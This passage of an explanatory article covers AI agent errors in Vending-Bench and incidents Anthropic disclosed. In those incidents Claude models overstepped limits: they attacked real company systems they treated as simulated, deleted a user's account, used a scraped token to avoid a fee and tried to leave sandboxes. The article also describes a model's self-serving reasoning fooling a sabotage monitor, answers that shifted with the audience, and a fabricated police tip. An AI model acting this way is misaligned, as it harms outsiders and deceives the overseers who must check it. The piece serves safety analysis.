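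Other failures involved things that no procedure covered. An engineer offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash looked up suppliers, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each and called the idea brilliant. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, which checking the price again wouldn't have revealed.

Claudius also accepted claims it could have checked. During a vote on the manager agent's name, an employee told it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After some more persuasion, Claudius announced that a human employee called Mihir had become chief executive. The project's staff had to give the job back to Cash. A list of votes would have shown the real result, but Claudius relied on someone who wanted a particular outcome.

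### The successor and its latest scores

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs its business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or try to trick it, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is now the agent's bank balance at the end, so hoarding stock no longer helps. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

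Models have become much better at this. The table gives average balances for several recent models. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 come from the September 2026 leaderboard. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The two newest results are from mid-November, as reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

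| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $5,422 |

The spread between runs also seems much smaller than in 2025. The September leaderboard lists a margin for each model's average, such as ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5. No margin in the top ten is above 19% of the average. If one of a model's five runs had ended with almost nothing, the standard error would be about a quarter of the average. So unless the margins measure something narrower than a standard error, none of those ten models had a run that collapsed as Sonnet's did.

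According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers. In 2025, by contrast, every model used its tools less as time went on, with a marked drop after about 120 days.

Knowing many facts doesn't make a model good at running a shop. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on AA-Omniscience but came 12th on Vending-Bench. According to Andon Labs, as reported by 新智元, the model recognised the test, suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were staged, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. This caution explained only part of the poor result, because the model also bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of things.

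Stronger models still get figures wrong. Andon Labs says models misremember prices "all the time", so it calls a false price a lie only if the right one was in the model's context at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, paid a supplier $1.35 per soda and told a competitor thirteen steps later that it was paying $1.00. Better memory could prevent a genuine mistake about a price the agent last saw months earlier, but it wouldn't have prevented this false claim.

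### How errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has, as noted earlier, about a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 independent steps. The same arithmetic applies to false beliefs that the agent never corrects. If p is the chance of one at each step, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The next table applies the formula to the lengths of some current agent tests, taken from a conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026).

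| Type of test | Steps | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Web research or using a desktop computer | 30 | 26% | 3% |
| Typical programming tasks | 75 | 53% | 7% |
| Hard programming, security or science tasks | 175 | 83% | 16% |
| A year of Vending-Bench 2 | 2,000 | nearly 100% | 86% |

To have a 50% chance of finishing the simulated year without a lasting false belief, an agent would have to form one no more than about once every 2,900 steps on average. The best models do well, which could mean that they rarely make serious mistakes, but the formula also leaves out a good deal.

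A single misunderstanding can cause errors in many steps. A model that thinks goods arrive first thing in the morning, for example, may get every delivery wrong. If half of all runs start with a misunderstanding that causes an error in 2% of steps, and the other half have no errors, the average is still 1% per step. But now only 43% of 100-step runs contain an error, and those runs contain more of them. This is closer to what Backlund and Petersson saw, with some runs going well for months and others failing within days.

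One false belief also makes others more likely. Sonnet would have had no reason to write to the FBI if it hadn't believed that it had closed the business. It misjudged one delivery and didn't recover, so counting the support team, the closure and the theft as three separate errors would exaggerate how often the model misjudges its situation.

Recovery works in the other direction. If 1% of steps produce a false belief but the agent eventually corrects nine out of ten, the chance of a lasting one in 100 steps falls from 63% to under 10%. The speed of the correction matters as well. Let r be the chance that an agent with a false belief corrects it at the next step. Over a long run, the share of time it spends with a false belief settles at

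p / (p + r)

because at that point new errors and corrections balance. With p at 1% and r at 20%, the agent is wrong about 5% of the time, and a false belief lasts five steps on average. If r is only 1%, it is wrong half the time. Two agents that make exactly the same number of mistakes can therefore have very different results.

Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one of the 2025 runs, but very slowly. It declared that its business had failed and stopped working. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email and noticed the date, which showed that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine restocked and made some sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at checking in its good runs, where it regularly asked the second agent what it had actually done. Most other models gave an instruction and didn't follow up.

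### When to look again

Checking everything before every step would be wasteful. In the original Vending-Bench, each look at the stock used up simulated time and some of the 2,000 messages. A check is worth making when

q × H > c

where q is the chance that the agent's belief is wrong, H is the harm that the check would prevent and c is its cost. Suppose Sonnet had been 95% sure that its business was beyond saving. Its average run gained about $1,700, so the remaining 5% chance was worth about $86. Looking in the storage room again would have cost a few simulated minutes or hours.

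How often an agent should check a fact depends on how that fact changes. The simulation calculates customers' purchases once a day, so counting the machine's stock each morning is enough until the agent restocks it. A delivery can arrive at any hour of the expected day. If the goods aren't there in the morning, the agent should look again in the afternoon, and it shouldn't send anyone to stock the machine until the goods appear on the storage list. An old balance can be good enough for planning, like the hotel price in the earlier example of live search, but the agent should check it again before making a purchase or concluding that it is ruined, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with about half its money left.

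An agent should also check its beliefs when something surprises it, regardless of the time. The failed restocking and the unexpected $2 fee both conflicted with what Sonnet believed. When that happens, the agent should first reread the source of its belief, here the supplier's email and the rules about the fee, before it looks for a fault or a culprit elsewhere.

Notes need the same care because they go out of date as the shop changes. "Order arrives on Tuesday" is useful on Monday, but by Wednesday an agent can't tell from it whether the order came. If each note includes its date and source, the agent can at least see that it is reading a supplier's forecast from two days ago. Requiring a source would also have helped with Claudius's note about the security meeting, since no message or calendar entry could have supported it.

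Developers can build some of these checks into the software, as Anthropic did when it left purchases to humans. But a check helps only if the agent interprets the result correctly. The second agent in Vending-Bench couldn't stock goods that weren't in storage, so the software stopped Sonnet's first mistaken action. Sonnet then treated the refusal as a breakdown. The business might have survived if the error message had shown that the order was still on its way and when the next delivery was due.

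## Deciding whether the world is real: four incidents in Claude's security tests

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook a simulation for reality when it reported its vending business to the FBI, and nobody was harmed. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had made the opposite mistake, gaining unauthorised access to real companies' systems that they thought were part of a security exercise.

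Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents on 30 July, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September. Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's case, a setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet, so Claude hadn't broken out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

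The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed some that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### A false statement in the instructions

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. In each exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

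The prompts stated that the model had no internet access. They didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic attributes the false statement to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

A false premise in the instructions can do more damage than a missing fact, because it changes how a model should interpret what it sees later. If a model is told it has no internet connection, it follows that anything that looks like a real website must be a copy. Some scepticism about whether the sites were real was reasonable, since designers of these exercises often add realistic details.

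But enough evidence should overturn even a strong premise. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that its environment is sealed, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99 and double with each independent observation. The agent should be 56% sure that the internet is real after seven observations, and 91% sure after ten. In practice, the observations aren't independent, because a perfect replica would produce all of them, though few people would build a replica of the whole internet for one exercise.

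Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model no rule to follow, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. The post also recommends that testers state which targets are in scope and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since agents often look elsewhere when their target is offline.

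### Mythos 5: "smells like the REAL internet"

Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognised that the fictional company in its exercise was simulated. It reached the real internet after about 30 of its nearly 1,900 actions but kept calling everything a simulation. By the end, its malicious software had run on 15 real systems, and it had entered a real security company's database.

At action 81 it did consider that the internet might be real, noting that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It next recognised that going ahead on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, it didn't recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof they were staged. Gemini 3 had likewise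 mistaken true news for fiction because of its date. When real security scanners examined its software, Claude treated them as scripted actors.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

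Some of that gap may be due to the false premise rather than to bias, because the copies saw the results without the preceding context. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model released the software, even though the premise hadn't changed and the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real.

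The decline wasn't entirely smooth. The software twice replaced the model's long history with a shorter version, and after the second replacement the share of answers acknowledging possible harm jumped to about 40%. The answer evidently depended a good deal on what remained in the context.

### The internal model: testing the question and getting it wrong

The second model was an internal Anthropic research model with capabilities similar to Mythos 5's. Its target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model ended up on the public internet while looking for the target.

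Unlike Mythos 5, it tried to find out where it was, using roughly 50,000 tokens on tests and deliberation. Some results suggested it was on the real internet, such as a security certificate that exactly matched a published fingerprint. Others looked odd, including a reply that came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real round trip. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and later assumed neighbouring systems were targets set up for other contestants.

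Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to a real internet, whereas the original had judged only 31% that way. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model repeated the mistake 75% of the time, concluding that it was in a simulation.

Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. It was also more responsive to criticism than Mythos 5. When researchers suggested that it had accepted signs of a simulation too easily and explained away other evidence, it conceded at least part of the point every time, and in 28% of its answers it concluded that the environment was real.

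### Opus 4.7: a real company, but whose permission?

Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. After failing to find the flag in the exercise, the model found the real company's website. It correctly noted that the site was real and that the accounts on it belonged to real users, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because of the name and because it could reach the site from the exercise machine. It made this mistake about the same company in four separate runs, and in one of them it deleted a user's account.

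When Anthropic paused the run to ask whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When asked if it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation didn't cover this. The model could evidently work this out, but when the researchers replayed key moments without such a question, it questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of the runs.

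The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and resembles this one. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It then found another organisation's machine and treated it as part of the exercise. It never called the environment simulated, and in only 1% of its reasoning passages did it consider that the machine might belong to someone unrelated. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

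### When the information is already there

The claim "This internet is simulated" fits the definition of hallucination, but it is a different problem from an invented birthday. A model invents a birthday because it lacks the date, whereas Mythos 5 and the internal model had good evidence in their contexts and explained it away or misread it. More evidence of the same kind might not have helped, because they could have explained that away too.

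Opus 4.7 correctly identified a real company, but its main error was drawing an unsupported conclusion about what it was allowed to do there. A fact-checker could have approved everything it said about the website without noticing this error.

### Rerunning the tests with different evidence

Anthropic used resampling to investigate what had driven the models' actions. The researchers cut a transcript just before an important decision, changed something in it, and had the same model continue from there many times. Another language model counted how often the harmful action followed. For continuations of several steps, a Claude model simulated the tool results, so the reruns didn't touch real systems.

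If a false belief caused an action, evidence that weakens the belief should make the action less common. The results differed between the three models.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Proceeded about 45% of the time, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route |
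| Internal model | Made the real company look fictitious | Stopped in 0% of reruns, down from 5.5% |
| Internal model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
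| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm note from the operator prohibiting access | Acted in 0% |

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission and ignored evidence about reality, which it had already accepted. This fits its own account of what it was doing.

The internal model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July. When the researchers replayed the moment at which it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs, the figure shown in the table. It might have stopped later in many of the other runs, but Anthropic can't tell. Adding a command to the instructions for ending a broken task without penalty worked much better. The model used it every time, within four turns of finding its target offline. Some of the harm may therefore have come from giving an agent an impossible task and no way to end it.

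The result for Mythos 5 is the most troubling. Adding signs of reality raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. In one rerun it wrote that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding anyway. A flat statement that the system was real did stop it, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near-certainty that a target was real before it would stop, when it should have held off unless it was nearly certain that the target was simulated.

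At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Even if that figure had been justified, going ahead would make sense under the rule for penalising wrong answers only if attacking a real system were less than 19 times as bad as progress in the exercise was good. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

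The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. The other two models showed the same pattern. In July, Anthropic suggested that a clear statement of scope at the start would probably have prevented the incidents. That may well have helped, but these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so software that repeats or enforces the limit seems safer.

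Resampling has its own weaknesses. The model may simply continue its earlier behavior, which is in the transcript before the cut, and the edited evidence may look unnatural. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Stated belief and actual belief

An agent's written reasoning is usually the easiest evidence to get of why it did something, but it can be incomplete or misleading. Mythos 5's answers depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-up answers and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic points out that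 contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the same belief.

The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tools' descriptions included a signal that the environment was real. This is weak evidence, because the descriptions can contain fabricated details. Some read as accusations, such as "building a justification for continuing", but that phrase could just as well be a summary of the text the model was writing.

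Mythos 5 may not have had one settled belief that it was hiding. The Stanford researchers found that a small model can state one year while its choice of tense implies another, and a larger model may be similarly inconsistent about whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Either way, supervisors face much the same practical problem, because an agent's claim to be in a simulation doesn't reliably show what it would do in a real environment.

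Mythos 5's stated belief that nothing real was at stake also misled an automated monitor designed to catch sabotage and very reckless actions. When Anthropic ran the transcript through the monitor, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the tool calls and results, it flagged about half.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model and its tools). In its view, the models had acted, "arguably reasonably", on false information they had been given. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone, and said it would train the model further on this.

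Outside critics objected that Anthropic was treating the models' written reasoning as a record of what they believed. They suspected that the models had adopted whatever belief let them finish the task, and proposed inserting the thought that the world was real into their reasoning to see whether the attack stopped. They also questioned the praise for the internal model, which had scanned about 9,000 targets before it recognised a real one. Anthropic had suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but warned that three isolated incidents couldn't establish this. The models had faced different situations, so a fair comparison would require testing them all in the same one.

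By the end of August, Anthropic was calling motivated reasoning and recklessness the main alignment failures, but it still said the test setup had contributed. The September report concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements.

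Parts of the July explanation still hold. A properly sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises or tried to conceal their actions. But the mistaken connection can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

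Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training, but one factor was probably its decision to leave out some tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that it couldn't succeed. Employees found the version of Mythos 5 trained without these tasks more usable, and the company released that version. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. When it resumed training from a midpoint with more such tasks, the average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Models also spend much of their training in simulations, where "this isn't real" is usually correct, which may lead them to assume the same whenever they are unsure.

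Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models. In September it announced an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR wants such investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. In October, METR staff also published a shorter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which is separate from the investigation of the incidents and based only on Anthropic's August risk report.

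### How newer models behave

Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation to test other models. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted scope, and a run counted as severely harmful if the model, for example, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. In another, a model doing ordinary programming work couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in.

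| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But they did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the security exercise, so the first column shows one exceptionally bad model rather than steady progress. In replays of the original incidents, Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the point where the internal model had begun to attack its neighbours. Mythos 5.1 held back about 75–85% of the time in all three incidents.

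Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. The simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often real tasks create similar conditions. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in these tests they were right. Some may have noticed clues, such as messages that seemed to be written by a language model. Attacking a fake company after correctly identifying a simulation doesn't show that a model would attack a real one, though Mythos 5 had also stated that an environment was simulated when it was real.

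Recognising a test could also make a model behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models improved because of their training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Telling these explanations apart would require a simulation that the models can't distinguish from the real internet, which Anthropic says is difficult to build.

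## False reports that reached the police and the military in 2026

During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made up a possible sighting in an unsolved murder. It reported the sighting through the public tip form on a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026.

Two months later, CNN reported that US forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had wrongly linked its cargo to nuclear weapons. No person saw the text in Philadelphia before the model sent it, but several people must have handled the claim about the ship, and aircraft still took off before anyone found the mistake.

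### An example task on a real page

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Haiku's assignment was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", which meant thinking of something a visitor might do on a page and then doing it. One page was about a murder and had a tip form, so sending a tip was an obvious choice.

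According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions. They didn't rule out submitting forms. A false tip requires no account or payment, and although a person might call it destructive, the word more readily suggests deleting or damaging something.

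The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page gave no description of the killer. The model had also left the name and contact fields empty. Anyone comparing the tip with the page could have noticed both problems in a minute, without knowing anything about the murder.

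Anthropic says Claude seems to have been "producing example content for the task, rather than trying to mislead anyone", though its view may change with further analysis. The explanation is plausible, since the wording is generic and the model had no evident use for a false lead. If it's right, the model wrote the tip as a sample, and not because it had the facts of the murder wrong, as a chatbot might get a birthday wrong. The sample would have been harmless in a mock-up of the website, but once the model submitted it, the police had a statement presented as a witness's and no way of knowing it was an example.

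In the security tests in the previous section, models were similarly confused and treated real companies as part of an exercise. Haiku may never have considered whether its page was real. Its task used the word "example", which suggests that the content doesn't matter, but involved live websites, where it does.

Jackson and colleagues had suggested that Haiku 4.5 might suit work with tools because it often declined questions it couldn't answer. The model didn't show the same caution with the police form. It can decline a question it can't answer in a factual test, but this task required invented content, and the error was sending that content to someone who would take it as real.

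### Ten weeks in the record

The police website flagged the tip as spam. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says the tip never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it. The police found no sign that their systems had been breached.

Officials haven't explained why the filter caught the tip, so it's hard to say whether it would catch another. The empty contact fields may have triggered it, in which case a tip with an invented name and telephone number might have got through. A person would have vetted the tip next. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the department treats tips as possible leads rather than facts. Vetting would probably have stopped this one from misleading a detective for long, but it would have taken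 time meant for real tips.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the transcript review that found most of the cases in the report. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic later extended it to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, looking for severe incidents before lesser ones. A false tip sent during an ordinary web test would have come late in that order, which probably explains much of the delay.

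Accounts differ on when the police heard about it. The police give 7 October in their statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* also reports. According to AFP, the two sides met the next day. In a note at the end of its report, Anthropic gives 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as it had completed its technical review. The two dates may refer to the first notice and the meeting.

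The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By their dates, the delay lasted 81 days. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incident for the first 72, and the company took the other nine to decide what it had found and tell the police. The trace had contained the invented sighting and the submission since the first night, but a trace can't prevent anything unless a person or a program checks it in time.

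Anthropic shut down the process that sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In tests, its new software blocked every case in the report. Blocking known cases is a reasonable minimum, but the tests are weak evidence of how the software will handle new ones.

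The police can confirm when the tip arrived, but most other details come from Anthropic. Rijo notes that the company hasn't disclosed how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed, or how often the behaviour occurred. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, the lab that reported on o3's invented actions, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification.

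An Anthropic agent also sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, according to a BBC report cited in *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). The department processed none of them. According to the same article, the tip is believed to be the first case of an AI system sending false information to a law-enforcement agency. It may only be the first case disclosed, because police who receive an anonymous false tip have little reason to suspect a language model.

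Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The false tip doesn't fit this pattern, because Haiku met no obstacle and did roughly what its instructions asked. Training a model to stop at obstacles would probably not have prevented the tip.

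### From a cargo list to aircraft

The report about the ship rests on weaker evidence. CNN published it on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources familiar with the incident. Many outlets repeated the story, but those I can trace all rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm it.

According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the cargo list of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons.

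The claim then went into an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US intelligence then indicated that the ship carried such components, which led American forces to prepare to intercept it. By then, a reader could easily have mistaken a chatbot's answer for an established finding. Barrientos's *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship Nearly Triggered a US Military* reports that aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error. The forces didn't board the ship.

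Some headlines go further than the reported facts, such as TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The reports describe preparations to intercept one vessel. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false pretext could have caused a serious confrontation, but nobody can know how China would have responded.

The accounts also disagree about the source of the original mistake. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst, Raw Story attributes it to a chatbot's bad guess, and Barrientos describes a chatbot fabricating the report. All three could be partly right, since the analyst may have accepted a chatbot's false answer. But the source of the mistake affects which check would have caught it.

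If the chatbot had named an item that wasn't on the manifest, anyone who compared its answer with the list would have found the error quickly. Suppose instead, to use a made-up example, that it correctly read an entry for vacuum pumps but concluded that they were for enriching uranium. Vacuum pumps have many civilian uses, so checking the manifest would only have confirmed that they were aboard. The reviewer would have needed a specialist, or more information about the pump model and the buyer. A tool receipt could likewise show that the chatbot had opened the manifest, but not what the cargo was for.

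The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that older, lower-end chatbots are particularly prone to false results. A better model might well have avoided this mistake, but even Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience in December 2026, answered about 12% of the benchmark's difficult questions wrongly. Questions about obscure cargo are closer to those than to everyday questions.

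### Why several readers can miss the same error

Adding reviewers helps most when they can make different mistakes. Suppose three people review a false claim, and each has a 70% chance of catching it. If their judgements are independent, all three miss it with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But suppose only the first sees the manifest. The other two see a well-written report that agrees with itself, and each has only a 10% chance of noticing a problem. The probability that the error gets through is then

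0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3%

That is nine times as high with the same number of reviewers. If the third person also gets the manifest, and so again has a 70% chance, the figure falls to 8.1%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a long chain of approval can offer little protection when everyone relies on the same summary.

It also seems sensible to let a reviewer look at the cargo list and form an opinion before reading the chatbot's explanation. The monitor that Anthropic ran over Mythos 5's attack flagged far more of the actions when it wasn't given the model's reasoning, though that monitor was software and people may behave differently.

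Summaries can be wrong even when no AI is involved. AFP's article lists the White House among the organisations affected by Claude's unintended actions. In its passage on government websites, Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. AFP seems to have mistaken an organisation that was told about the incidents for one that was affected by them. Readers can spot the discrepancy only if they have Anthropic's text.

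### How well people catch AI errors

Recent research suggests that this kind of checking is hard. The journalists in the BBC and EBU study sometimes needed hours to check a single chatbot answer, even though news was a subject they knew well.

The AgentHallu annotators had an easier starting point because they were given the right answers. They almost always agreed on whether an agent's run had ended in a wrong result, but less often on which step had caused it. The gap suggests that people can recognise a wrong result far more easily when they have something reliable to compare it with. However, the annotators could have agreed and still been wrong, and an analyst can reject a false report without finding the first faulty step.

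Neither study put people under military time pressure or measured how often a busy officer catches one false claim in a fluent report. Both probably show people at their best, since the participants knew they were supposed to look for errors. An officer reading an intelligence report to plan an operation may not think to check the cargo again.

Ordinary agents can also submit more than people have time to review. If an agent submits 500 forms a day and each takes three minutes to check, one reviewer would need 25 hours to check a day's forms. Checking a random 2% would take half an hour but would miss any particular bad form 98% of the time. A company can use such samples to estimate how often its agent submits bad forms, but to stop a false murder tip, it has to pick out the sensitive forms before the agent sends them.

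A specific label can help a reviewer find what to check. "Prepared with AI assistance" helps little if it appears on most of the documents an officer reads. A writer could instead note beside the claim that a chatbot had inferred the cargo's purpose from the manifest and that no specialist had confirmed it. Anyone who copies the claim into another document also has to copy the label, or the readers furthest from the evidence will not see the warning.

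### Holding back the actions that can't be undone

Careful review is slow, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent can read about unsolved murders and draft a tip without affecting an investigation, so the risk in Philadelphia came from submitting the form.

Software can enforce that boundary fairly well. Browsers normally use a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to send a form that changes something. A developer could let a test agent make GET requests freely and hold every POST request until a person approves it. The rule isn't perfect, because some websites use POST for harmless searches and others let a GET request change data. But it doesn't depend on the model recognising that a police form is sensitive.

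Another option is to run the test on saved copies of websites, so that submitted forms don't reach anyone. Anthropic has moved some of its public evaluations offline. Saved copies make the test less realistic, since they go out of date and may not respond as the real sites do, but testing whether a model can fill in a form shouldn't require sending the form to a real police department.

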